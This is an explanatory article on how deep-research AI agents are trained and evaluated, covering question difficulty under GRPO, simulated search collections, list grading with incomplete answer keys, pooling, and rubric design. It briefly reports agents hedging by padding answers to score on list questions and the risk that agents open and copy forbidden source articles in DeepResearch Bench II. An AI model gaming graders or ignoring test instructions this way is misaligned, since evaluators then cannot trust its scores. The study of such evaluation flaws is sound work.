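GPT-5.5 scored 26% on this set, compared with 45.67% on the human-written one. The third filter kept only questions that two other models had failed, so the lower score doesn't show that Opus writes harder questions than people do. Selecting questions that models fail also tends to select faulty ones, as the *FORT-Searcher* audit found. Fourteen of the 100 questions are labeled as having evidence that the agent couldn't reach, which may have more to do with the website than with the agent's research skills.

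The machine-made questions also differ from the human-written ones in length and topic. They average 248 characters, compared with 174, and a third are about science, technology or academia, compared with 7%. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from the wording alone. Given one question of each kind, it would pick out the machine-made one about 89% of the time. For this reason, they report results for the two sets separately and treat the machine-made set as a stress test. An agent trained on thousands of such questions might get better at that style without improving much on questions that people write.

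There is a more basic reason not to train GPT-5.4-mini on this set. It failed every question.

### Why difficulty has to match the agent

Several of these projects train their agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The agent attempts the same question several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

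Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, of which two succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so the differences are all zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and the software sets the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by it. The agent has run eight long searches, but the final-answer reward doesn't change the model. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed, because every reward then equals the average of 1.

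How often this happens depends on how hard the question is for this particular agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *G* attempts succeed with probability *p*^*G* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The chance that the rewards differ is therefore 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*. For eight attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that the rewards differ | Attempts run per useful group |
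|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 104 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 24 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 104 |

A group of attempts at a question is useful for training only if the rewards differ. Getting a useful group takes about seven times as much computing for a question the agent solves one time in a hundred as for one it solves one time in ten. A question it almost always solves is just as wasteful. Increasing the group from 8 attempts to 64 makes the rewards differ about 47% of the time on the 1% question, but takes eight times as much computing.

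Developers can remove easy questions with little risk. Before training WebSailor, Li and colleagues dropped every question that the agent got right in all eight trial attempts. During training, they also discarded groups of attempts that all had the same result and replaced them with copies of other questions from the same batch. This was two to three times faster than the usual method of running new questions until the batch was full.

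Removing questions that the agent never solves is riskier. A developer who deletes every question still unsolved after eight attempts will lose about 43% of the questions that the agent has a 10% chance of solving on each attempt. But keeping the unsolved questions means keeping broken ones too, because an agent that finds the right answer to a question with a wrong key scores zero every time. More attempts help to separate hard questions from broken ones. After 32 attempts, only about 3% of the questions with a 10% success rate would still be unsolved. A stronger model can also try the remaining questions, but if it fails on one too, that question may be either very hard or broken.

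The alternative is to improve the agent before reinforcement learning begins. WebSailor first learned to imitate just over 2,000 successful searches by other models, because otherwise its early rewards would have been close to zero. TRACE instead gives credit for individual steps, so the agent can still learn from a group of attempts that all fail.

Difficulty also changes during training. An agent may solve a question 10% of the time in the first week and 90% of the time later, so a question set that suited it at the start gradually stops being useful. The pipeline in *WebSailor-V2* keeps generating and filtering questions based on how training is going. InfoSeek can adjust the size of its trees, but its evidence that bigger trees make harder questions comes from a model answering without search. That model's failure rate rose from 88.1% on the smallest trees to 94.1% on the largest. This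 doesn't show how much harder the questions are for an agent that can search.

*WebSailor-V2* reports that training a model directly on BrowseComp's questions gave "substantially poorer" results than training it on synthetic data. Li and colleagues suggest that the human-written questions are too few and too inconsistent to learn from. A mismatch in difficulty may also help to explain the result, because their agent solved only 24.4% of BrowseComp before reinforcement learning and may almost never have got many of the questions right.

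### Building the search engine along with the questions

Repeated attempts make searching expensive. A single attempt can involve hundreds of searches, and commercial search services charge for each one and limit how many a customer can make. Beyond a certain point, buying more computers doesn't speed up training because they all wait for search results.

DR Tulu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released on 1 December 2026 with *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, avoids this by training entirely on saved pages. Earlier agents trained on saved pages, often a copy of Wikipedia, tended to do worse than those trained on the live web. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues designed the questions, the grading method and the collection of pages together, in a framework called DR-Anything.

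DR-Anything starts with a collection of documents, such as company filings or scientific papers, and as few as 100 seeds, which can be entities or questions from users. A deep research agent explores the collection from each seed and writes a question based on what it finds, along with a verifier for checking answers. DR-Anything then predicts the searches an agent would probably make while working on the question, runs them once on the real web, and adds the resulting pages to the local collection.

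This last step matters because a collection with only the supporting pages would be too easy to search. An agent looking for a company's 2023 revenue should also come across the 2022 figure, a competitor's report and an inaccurate news story. When Chen and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed only the pages, the expanded collection produced a better agent than a fixed one such as Wikipedia.

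The average time spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8 seconds, and the bill for search services fell from $4,548 to $17.52. Adding computers speeds up training again because there is no outside limit on searches.

To test whether skills learned in simulation carry over to the live web, Chen and colleagues trained agents in each setting in three areas (general web search, finance and science), then evaluated them on the live web. Average accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training in simulation. The 2.8-point lead is too small to prove that simulation is better, and they claim only that it is no worse. Their use of simulation goes further than that of *WebSailor-V2*, whose team tuned their methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia but did the final training on the live web.

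Agents trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. One plausible reason is that a good search engine finds the right page on the first try, so the agent gets little practice at rewording failed queries.

The finished model, DR-Tulu2-4B, has only four billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without imitating a larger model. It averages 49.3% across ten benchmarks, against 39.6% for the best earlier open deep research agent, and scores 44.6% on BrowseComp. That is impressive for its size but less than half the score of the best commercial models. It is unclear whether simulation would work as well for those models, because a stronger agent may run searches that the framework didn't predict, and the pages it needs would be missing from the collection.

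## How do you grade a list when nobody has the complete one?

A question about one film has one answer to store. Many research requests instead ask for every item of a kind, such as all the papers that two people wrote together. An agent can get these wrong in two ways, by including papers that don't belong or by leaving out papers that do. Two numbers measure this:

precision = correct items returned ÷ all items returned

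recall = correct items returned ÷ all correct items that exist

An agent that returns one genuine joint paper and stops has perfect precision and poor recall. An agent that returns everything either person ever published has perfect recall and poor precision. Test makers often combine the two in a kind of average called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by guessing freely. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee et al., 2026) uses it to rank agents on 900 research questions, many of which ask for lists. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent came first with an F1 of 81.9%, but its answer matched the key exactly on only 66% of the questions.

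Recall is harder to measure because it requires a count of all the correct items that exist, and the grader only has a count of those in the answer key.

### What an incomplete key does to the score

Suppose the test maker took a key of eight joint papers from a bibliographic database. The agent returns ten papers, and seven of them are in the key. Two others are real joint papers from small workshops that the database doesn't cover. The last is a mistake, because one of its authors only shares a name with the right person.

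The grader counts seven matches out of ten and reports a precision of 0.7. The true precision is 0.9, since nine of the ten papers are correct. Measured recall is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. True recall is unknown, but it is at most 0.9, because at least ten joint papers exist (the eight in the key and the two it lacks). If there are five more that neither the agent nor the test maker found, true recall is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6. Gaps in a key can only lower measured precision, but they can make measured recall too high or too low.

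The errors can also put agents in the wrong order. Compare the first agent with a second one that returns only the seven papers in the key, and assume that exactly ten joint papers exist:

| Agent | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True precision | True recall | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ten papers | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Returns seven papers | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

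The second agent found less and scored much higher.

The outdated key in OpenAI's hallucination test had the same effect. If the key lists three of a person's children and the agent correctly names four, precision falls to 0.75 and the fourth child is counted as a hallucination. The error probably hurts a browsing agent more than an older model that answers from memory, because the older model may well have learned the same outdated list. OpenAI still measured fewer hallucinations from deep research than from its earlier models, so the real gap was probably wider. OpenAI noticed the problem only when it reviewed the results.

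Gupta and colleagues have a separate category for answers that contain everything in the key plus something extra. About 10% of the Gemini agent's answers and about 8% of GPT-5 Pro's fell into it. They interpret this as hedging, and sometimes it clearly is, as when an agent answers "Brazil and Italy" to a question about who won the 1994 World Cup. But an answer that adds a correct item missing from the key falls into the same category.

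At least one DeepSearchQA question had such a gap, although three reviewers had researched each question without seeing the stored answer. It asks for basketball players drafted by NBA teams between 2015 and 2024 who were born in the first week of August and averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) audited this question along with others from four existing datasets, and found that Sasha Vezenkov also qualifies. He averaged more than 15 points per game in the EuroLeague, and the question doesn't say the season has to be in the NBA. In another dataset, a count of Louisa May Alcott's siblings left out a brother who lived for two days.

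A key is even harder to interpret when it records one group's choices. *TaxoBench* (2026) asks agents to find the literature on a topic and uses the papers that experts cited as the key. In the main test, OpenAI's o3 had the best recall, at 20.9%, and Grok had the best precision, at 29.4%. Even o3 therefore missed about four-fifths of the papers that experts thought worth citing. The low precision is harder to interpret, because a relevant paper that the experts didn't cite counts as an error. In a later test of three newer agents, the best recall was 25.1%. These agents gained recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their measured precision, but the key can't show how many of the additional papers were irrelevant.

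### Pooling what many systems find

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced this problem decades ago. In the first test collections, people judged every document for every topic, but *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that this is practical only for small collections. Judging a random sample doesn't work either. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) points out that relevant documents are so rare that a sample small enough to judge would probably contain none.

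The usual solution is pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed in the 1970s. Organisers run many search systems on the same topic, merge the top results from each into one pool, and have people judge only the documents in it. Most measures then treat any document outside the pool as irrelevant. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, built its early collections this way.

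For a list task, a test maker would build the key by running several agents, merging their lists, removing duplicates and checking every remaining item. The key would then include both workshop papers, and the first agent's precision would correctly be 0.9. An agent's recall would be the share of the key that it found. But the key would still lack any paper that no agent found, and agents that use the same search engine are likely to miss the same papers.

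The method has a mixed record with systems that didn't contribute to the pool. Justin Zobel found in the 1990s that a pool's quality depends on how varied the systems are and how far down their results the judges go, but that the TREC collections of the time scored outside systems fairly. The 2022 study found that one of them, TREC-8, was also fair to much newer neural search systems. But *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) warns that old collections can be biased against new techniques. If a new system finds good documents that no earlier system found, those documents count as errors, and researchers may abandon a promising idea.

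Pooling is likely to be less reliable with browsing agents. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues moved 423 questions onto a fixed collection of 553 million documents and pooled the pages that three agents had retrieved. Judging the pool added 3,456 new supporting documents, counting duplicate copies. Of these, 86% were found by only one agent, and just 60 documents were found by all three. These figures understate the overlap between agents, because earlier searches had already collected the more obvious pages. Still, a fourth agent would probably have added many more. The team also judged only the new pages that matched certain phrases, about a tenth of the new pages, and the rest count as irrelevant.

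The overlap between agents' lists can give a rough estimate of how many items they all missed. Suppose one agent finds nine joint papers, another finds eight, and six are on both lists. The second agent found two-thirds of the first agent's papers. If its eight papers are also two-thirds of all the joint papers, there are twelve in total. The two lists contain eleven different papers, so about one is still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every paper is equally easy to find. Two agents that use the same search engine are not independent, so their lists overlap more and the combined list looks more complete than it is.

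Sometimes a test maker can establish that a list is complete. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues accept as evidence a document that gives the full list or its size, or a fixed set of candidates that can all be checked, such as the 50 US states. Otherwise, one agent searches for missing members, a second agent looks for any the first missed, and one of the researchers reviews the result. They call this a best effort because guaranteeing completeness would require reading all 553 million documents. Test makers can measure recall more reliably by choosing questions with a fixed set of candidates, but that excludes requests like the one from Fulford's friend, who wanted products similar to a planned one.

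### Checking each item against its source

A grader can also ignore how many items the complete list has and check whether each returned item is correct. Where a partial key exists, only the unmatched items need checking, and a sample may be enough. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests agents that look for faults in apps, using deliberately planted faults as the key. Agents can also find real faults that nobody planted, so the team audited 20 unmatched reports per agent to separate these from false alarms.

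The same audit would work for a list of papers. Suppose an agent returns 100 papers, 70 match the key, and a person checks 10 of the other 30 and finds 6 correct. The best estimate is that 18 of the 30 are correct, which raises the estimated precision from 0.70 to 0.88. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.80 to 0.95. Distinguishing two agents whose precision differs by only a few points would take a much larger audit.

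Perplexity's *WANDR*, a test built by the AI search company, applies source checking to high-volume research, in which an agent has to find many items and back them with evidence. One task concerns former heads of research and development at pharmaceutical companies. The agent has to submit its findings as files, and the grader then works through four steps:

1. It fetches the web pages that the agent submitted.
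2. It standardises the names of people, companies and other entities.
3. It removes duplicates, so that an agent can't raise its count by listing "Pfizer" and "Pfizer Inc." separately.
4. It uses an OpenAI model to judge the results.

In the example of the joint papers, a check like this should accept both workshop papers if the agent cites a page that lists the two authors. It should reject the paper by the person with the same name if the page gives enough detail to tell the two people apart. An accurate grader would get a precision of 0.9 without an answer key. The same principle applies to checking claims in a written report, but someone first has to separate the claims from the prose.

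Source checking gives very little information about recall, since an agent with nine verified papers gets the same result whether ten exist or fifty. Graders can still compare agents by how many verified papers each one finds. A task could also ask for a set number of items, say 100, and score the share delivered, but this measures output, not completeness. Source checking also favours items that are easy to document, since a genuine paper will fail if its only page no longer loads.

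Perplexity makes one of the six agents that WANDR is set up to run, so results from other organisations would be useful. The tasks and grader are public, but Perplexity warns that a full run can be very expensive.

### Splitting the task into table cells

The third approach is to ask for a table and grade each cell. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 200 tasks based on real user queries. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The answer key for that task has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. The grader matches rows by date, then compares their cells using a rule for each column. Dates must match exactly, while a model grader checks whether two venue names refer to the same place.

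The strictest score gives credit only for a perfect table. An agent that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently, would complete the concert table without an error only about 7% of the time. The best system in the original test produced perfect tables in 5.1% of attempts. Ten people who each worked alone on two tasks produced 4 perfect tables out of 20, or 20%. F1 calculated over cells distinguishes a nearly perfect table from a useless one much better. The people scored 82.4% on this measure, and the best system scored 62.2%.

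By August 2026, OpenRouter had measured a cell F1 of 84.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine, slightly above the human score, but the human trial was too small for the difference to mean much. Scores depend heavily on the model and tools. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*, report an average of about 66% for GPT-5.6 Luna with several existing search methods, on a random sample of 100 of the tasks.

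Even with partial credit, an agent that finds a concert missing from the key gets five extra cells marked wrong. Wong and colleagues reduced the risk of missing rows by having several people search repeatedly and compare their results, and by choosing tasks with stable, public answers. Recall still measures only how much of the key an agent found, which may differ from how much of the complete list it found.

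*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by telling the agent which entities to research. Each of its 100 tasks is a table comparing eight entities, such as car makers, on eight dimensions, which gives 64 cells per task and 6,400 in total. Only one dimension needs a figure that a source states directly. Four need a calculation from several figures, two cover a scenario or projection, and one tests what the agent does when sources conflict or the figure isn't public. The agent has 30 minutes and 200 tool calls to fill the table.

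A correct value with a sound derivation earns 1, a partly correct answer 0.5, a marginally relevant attempt 0.25 and anything else 0. One cell is for the gross profit per vehicle at BYD, the Chinese car maker. The reference answer is about 28,500 yuan, which is car revenue of 602 billion yuan times a margin of 20.2%, divided by 4.27 million vehicles. GPT-5.5 found all three figures but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan, and received 0.5. That mistake should give an answer 29% too high, yet Xie and colleagues describe the answer as 34% too low, so either the model's calculation or their account of it must contain another error.

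Some cells have "not available" as the correct answer. An agent that says so and explains why gets full marks, one that gives a wide range with an estimation method gets half, and one that gives a precise number gets nothing. This discourages agents from making up figures, but if the key is wrong and a figure does exist, an agent that finds it in a filing the experts missed also gets nothing.

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the nine models tested, at 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8%. The average was 27.2%. An agent could get 25% with a marginally relevant attempt in every cell, so these scores are not percentages of correct cells. GPT-5.5 was also the grader. In a check of 200 cells, its agreement with human graders was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

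Two people also classified 500 failed cells by cause. Only 12% to 14% of the failures came from not finding a source, and Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the models averaged only 32.8% even on cells that required a directly stated figure. Every agent was also given the names of all eight entities, so the test didn't measure how many it would have found on its own. In WideSearch, where agents had to find the rows themselves, recall was well below precision in every part of the test.

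## How does a rubric make a long report gradable, and where do its criteria come from?

DeepWeb-Bench could grade its tables cell by cell because every cell had its own reference answer. A written report comparing gene therapies for haemophilia has no cells, and two good reports might have few sentences in common. A model grader could read the whole report and give it seven out of ten, but readers couldn't tell from the score why the report earned it or what would have raised it.

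A rubric replaces that single verdict with many small ones, one for each of its weighted criteria. Some criteria describe mistakes and have negative weights. The usual formula is:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

A very short rubric for the haemophilia report might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the three gene therapies that the FDA has approved | +5 | Yes |
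| Distinguishes durability in haemophilia A from haemophilia B | +3 | No |
| Gives the list price of at least one product | +2 | Yes |
| Says that new patients can still get Beqvez | −4 | Yes |

The criterion about Beqvez describes an error, so "met" means the report contains that error. The score is (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2), or 0.3. Deleting the false claim would raise the score to 0.7.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *ResearchRubrics*, with weights from −5 to +5. They also tried half credit for criteria that a report partly meets, which would give the example a score of 0.45 if the grader gave half credit for durability. They call criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 mandatory, but the formula doesn't enforce this. A report that names none of the approved products, but explains durability, gives a price and avoids the error, scores 0.5, more than the report in the table.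 Sharma and colleagues note that an overall score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the basics or just a lack of polish.

*DRACO* (2026), a test from Perplexity, has far heavier penalties, of up to 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation. Its medical tasks have about 29 positive criteria each, worth at most 20 points apiece. Even if every criterion were worth the maximum and a report met them all, one such recommendation would cut its score from 100% to below 15%. Negative scores count as zero. The test also reports a pass rate, which ignores the weights and counts each avoided error as a pass. A blank page would have a pass rate of just over 10%, because about a tenth of the criteria describe errors.

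A model does the grading in all these tests, which keeps it cheap. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade 50 criteria at a time, which cost about 25 cents per task.

### Nuggets

Researchers were grading answers this way long before language models could write reports. In 2003 the TREC search evaluations began to include questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?", which have no single answer. For each question, an assessor read the answers from all the systems, did some research, and wrote a list of "nuggets", which were facts that an assessor could definitely say were or weren't in an answer. The assessor also labelled each nugget "vital" or "okay". For AARP, the American organisation for older people, the fact that it had over 30 million members was "vital", and the fact that volunteers did most of its work was "okay".

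An answer's score depended mainly on the share of the vital nuggets it contained. Each nugget in the answer, vital or okay, allowed it another 100 characters, and an answer that exceeded its total allowance lost marks. Length stood in for precision because assessors had found it impossible to list every fact in an answer.

In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) criticised the split between vital and okay nuggets. An answer with every okay nugget about AARP but no vital one would score zero. Some questions had only one vital nugget. For the F16 fighter, it was that the first F16s were built in 1974, so a system that left out the date scored zero whatever else it found. The median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005, so scores on those questions hardly distinguished mediocre systems from useless ones.

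The labels were also one person's opinion. When Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine more people label the same nuggets, each set of labels ranked the systems a little differently, and they saw no reason to prefer the official set. They proposed weighting each nugget by the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest number for any nugget. If the top nugget gets eight votes out of ten, it has a weight of 1, and a nugget with four votes has a weight of 0.5. Rankings based on these weights agreed better with the individual assessors, and adding one extra assessor brought most of the improvement. TREC used the method in 2006, and Dang and Lin (2007) found that it made the results more stable and better at separating systems.

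Today's rubrics keep the small verdicts and graded weights and add penalties for errors, but they have mostly dropped the length allowance. A longer report has more chances to meet a criterion, and Sharma and colleagues found a moderate correlation between length and score for Gemini's and OpenAI's reports (0.24 to 0.28). That may be fair if the extra text is informative, but it also takes time to read, which the score doesn't reflect unless the rubric has a negative criterion for verbosity.

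### Criteria that people write

People wrote all the criteria in ResearchRubrics, without using language models to write any of them. One person wrote each task and its criteria, a second worked with the first to revise them, and a third reviewed the result independently. The paper calls these people experts, meaning they had a strong background in science or engineering and worked on subjects they knew, though they were not necessarily specialists.

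The 101 tasks have 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task and over an hour per criterion. *ProfBench* (2025), a test with 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, explains that sets like these stay small because each task takes a long time and people such as physics PhDs with industry experience are hard to recruit.

People who write rubrics can include criteria for things the user didn't ask for but a knowledgeable person would expect. A good explanation of a medical treatment, for example, mentions side effects even if the question doesn't. Between 45% and 50% of the agents' failures came from missing these implicit requirements or failing to connect information from different sources. Gemini's agent scored highest at release, with 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. Without half credit, all three scores dropped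 by six to eight points.

To build DRACO, Perplexity sampled 1,000 English requests that its users made in September and October 2025. All had apparently gone badly, because the user either gave a thumbs-down or seemed unhappy afterwards. A model removed personal details, rewrote the requests to be clearer and broader, and filtered out those without clear criteria for success. Perplexity then chose 100 of the remaining requests. The rewriting changed the requests a great deal. For example, a hurried note about industrial automation, robotics and government initiatives became a four-part brief on Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with a list of preferred sources and an appendix of links. It is much easier to write a rubric for the brief, but the task is no longer the one the user typed.

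Twenty-six professionals, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. A first draft usually took 45 to 60 minutes. After a second expert approved a rubric, Perplexity used it to grade its own agent. If the agent scored above 90%, the task went back to the original author, which happened to about 45% of the tasks. Sending tasks back keeps the test difficult, but an author who has to make a rubric harder may add obscure points instead of important ones. The finished rubrics have 3,934 criteria, and about half of them check specific facts.

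Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search (59.8%), Gemini's agent (59.0%) and OpenAI's (52.1%). Perplexity also made the test, which invites suspicion, but parts of the design worked against its agent. The tasks came from requests that had gone badly on Perplexity's own product, and rubrics were sent back when its agent scored high on them. However, Perplexity chose what context to add to the requests by studying which ones its product handled well.

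### Criteria from expert reports

Another way to save labour is to start from a report that an expert has already written. For DeepResearch Bench II, Li, Du and colleagues collected 132 openly licensed review articles and institutional reports. They turned each one into a task and a rubric in four stages:

1. A language model reads the article and writes a task, along with criteria based on what the article says.
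2. A model grades the article with its own rubric. If the article meets less than 90% of the criteria for either information or analysis, the criteria probably contain invented content, and the model has to start again.
3. People remove illogical or redundant criteria and clarify the wording.
4. Specialists in the field check that each criterion matters for the task, agrees with the article and relies on public information.

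The specialists spent more than 400 hours on this, or about three hours per task. This work produced 9,430 criteria, an average of 71 per task and nearly three times as many as in ResearchRubrics. A report's score is the share of criteria it meets, all weighted equally. OpenAI's agent had the highest score at release, 45.4%. It met 89% of the criteria for presentation but only 40% of those for finding information. An undated leaderboard from Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* has a higher top score of 56.1%, on 130 public tasks.

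An agent could score well by finding the source article and copying it. Li and colleagues told the agents not to open the source articles and gave no credit for points a report took from them, but they couldn't stop commercial products from opening the pages.

ResearchQA uses the same idea on a larger scale, with fewer criteria per question. It has 21,400 questions from 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Many of the criteria come from survey papers, some come from a model's own knowledge, and some check for citations.

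A single article reflects one author's choices about what to discuss, so *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 3,079 Chinese financial reports and identifies questions that recur in reports of the same type. Reports on oil and gas producers, for instance, often discuss what gives a company an advantage over its competitors and whether the advantage can last. The rubric for that type breaks this question into smaller checks, such as whether the report compares the company with named competitors, not just an industry average. The rubrics contain 8,160 checks across 99 types of report, and each rubric works for any company, industry or policy of its type.

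Wang and colleagues weight questions in nearly the opposite way to the nugget method. They give a weight of 10 to questions that most of the expert reports address and 20 to less common ones, which they judged to require deeper analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among ten models under most of the weightings they tried, but GLM-5.3 would have come first if only the common questions had counted.

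### Criteria that a model writes

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) automated nearly everything in *DRBench Pro*. They picked 48 Wikipedia articles, two for each of 24 subject areas, and followed links outward for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep, up to 50 from the starting article and up to five from each later one. The links form a tree with the starting article at the root. Each task uses ten of the tree's main branches, and the same model writes a broad research question about them without listing what they contain.

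Each link in those ten branches becomes one criterion, which the report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The 144 tasks have 44,102 criteria in total, or about 306 per task.

The tree also affects the scoring. Suppose a task has ten branches with 30 criteria each. A report that covers two branches completely and ignores the other eight meets 60 criteria. So does a report that covers six points in every branch. A simple count gives both 20%, although they are very different reports. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate two scores. Breadth gives every branch equal weight, so a branch with many criteria can't dominate. Depth gives more weight to the branches that a report explores furthest, and reduces the credit for a distant fact if the report leaves out the link that leads to it. The overall score for a task combines them:

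overall = √(breadth × depth)

Three experts rated 72 reports without using the rubric. The overall score matched their ranking much more closely than a simple count of criteria met did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.60.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest overall at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. Because another Claude model had built the test, Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its score on these cases fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Changing the model that writes the rubric can therefore affect a score more than switching between two leading agents.

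A good report also probably doesn't need to meet all 306 criteria. In a sample of 24 tasks, about 80% of the linked subjects were three Wikipedia links from the starting article. A report about the television executive Lew Grade, one of the test's subjects, could sensibly leave out most subjects that far from his article. The team checked by hand that all 144 questions were worth researching, but a good answer to such a question doesn't have to cover every linked subject.

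The DeepResearch Bench test from 2025 gives a model even more freedom. Experts wrote its 100 tasks, but there is no fixed rubric. In its grading method, called RACE, a model reads the task and decides how much comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability should each count. It then writes criteria under those four headings and scores two reports against them, the agent's and a reference report. The final score is:

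RACE score = agent's score ÷ (agent's score + reference's score)

A report that earns the same marks as the reference gets 50%. If the reference gets 8 out of 10 and the agent's report gets 6, the result is 6 ÷ (6 + 8), or 43%. A report with only half the reference's marks still gets 33%, so small differences in the final score can reflect large differences in quality. Du and colleagues chose this method because models that grade reports one at a time tend to give them all high marks.

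The reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research as it was in April 2025, so a score of 50% means that a model rates a report about as good as one from that early commercial product. At release, Gemini's agent scored 48.9%, OpenAI's 47.0% and Perplexity's 42.3%. Gemini's score is to be expected, because its reports were compared with others by the same product. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) shows that developers were still using the same references more than a year later. Sharma and colleagues call the design circular, since models write both the criteria and the references.

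*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model on human preferences to write the criteria. Its main purpose is to provide rewards for training.

The same agent gets quite different scores from these methods:

| Test | Who writes the criteria | Tasks | Criteria per task | Best score at release | OpenAI's deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
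| ResearchRubrics | People | 101 | 26 | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| DRACO | Experts with a model's help | 100 | 39 | 70.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepResearch Bench II | A model, from expert articles, with expert revision | 132 | 71 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| DRBench Pro | A model, from Wikipedia links | 144 | 306 | 57.0% | 49.5% |
| DeepResearch Bench | A model, for each task | 100 | Up to about 25 | 48.9% | 47.0% |

OpenAI's agent may have changed between tests, and the tasks and graders differ too. But a 21-point range for one product shows that "the agent meets 60% of the criteria" means little unless you know what the criteria are.

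### A good report that the rubric didn't foresee

Suppose an agent responds to the haemophilia request by pointing out that two of the three gene therapies are no longer sold in the US and the third is in short supply. It then compares them with ordinary drugs such as Hympavzi, because that is the choice most patients face. This may be the most useful report possible, but the four-criterion rubric gives no credit for that argument.

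Experts also differ in what they cover. Wang and colleagues found that a typical expert report addresses only about 54% of the questions that recur in reports of its type. When they graded the agents using only the questions that came up in one expert report per task, the average score rose by 10.5 points and the ranking changed considerably. Its correlation with the ranking from the full rubric was 0.60, where 1 means the same order. They selected these questions from the finished rubric rather than writing a new rubric from each report, so the result only approximates grading with a single-source rubric.

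Their finding casts doubt on whether scores below 50% on DeepResearch Bench II show a substantial gap between AI agents and human experts, as Li, Du and colleagues conclude. The original article meets nearly all the criteria, but the criteria came from that article. It would be fairer to compare the agents' reports with a second expert's report on the same question, graded with the same rubric. If experts in other fields overlap as little as the financial analysts did, that report would also lose many marks.

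Combining several sources improves coverage. In RubricAtlas, three reports together cover 79% of the questions and ten cover 96%. But a method based on recurring questions will still miss an original one. The TREC assessors partly solved this by writing their nuggets after reading the systems' answers, so they could include good points they hadn't thought of themselves. A developer can do the same with a sample of reports, as long as someone then regrades every agent with the new criteria.

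### Criteria that overlap

Overlapping criteria count the same thing more than once. The official nuggets for AARP included both "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements". Both were rated only "okay", so the duplicate had little effect on the score. In a weighted rubric, a duplicate can change which report scores highest.

Suppose the author of the haemophilia rubric adds a criterion worth 3, "says that clotting factor levels tend to fall in haemophilia A". This largely repeats the criterion about durability. Compare a report that names the products and gives a price with one that explains durability and gives a price, and assume that neither makes the error about Beqvez:

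| Report | Score with the original rubric | Score with the overlapping criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Names the products, gives a price | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54 |
| Explains durability, gives a price | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 | 8 ÷ 13 = 0.62 |

The ranking of the two reports changes even though the reports themselves don't. This is more likely when a rubric has many small criteria, because splitting one finding into five criteria makes it count five times as much unless the weights are adjusted too.

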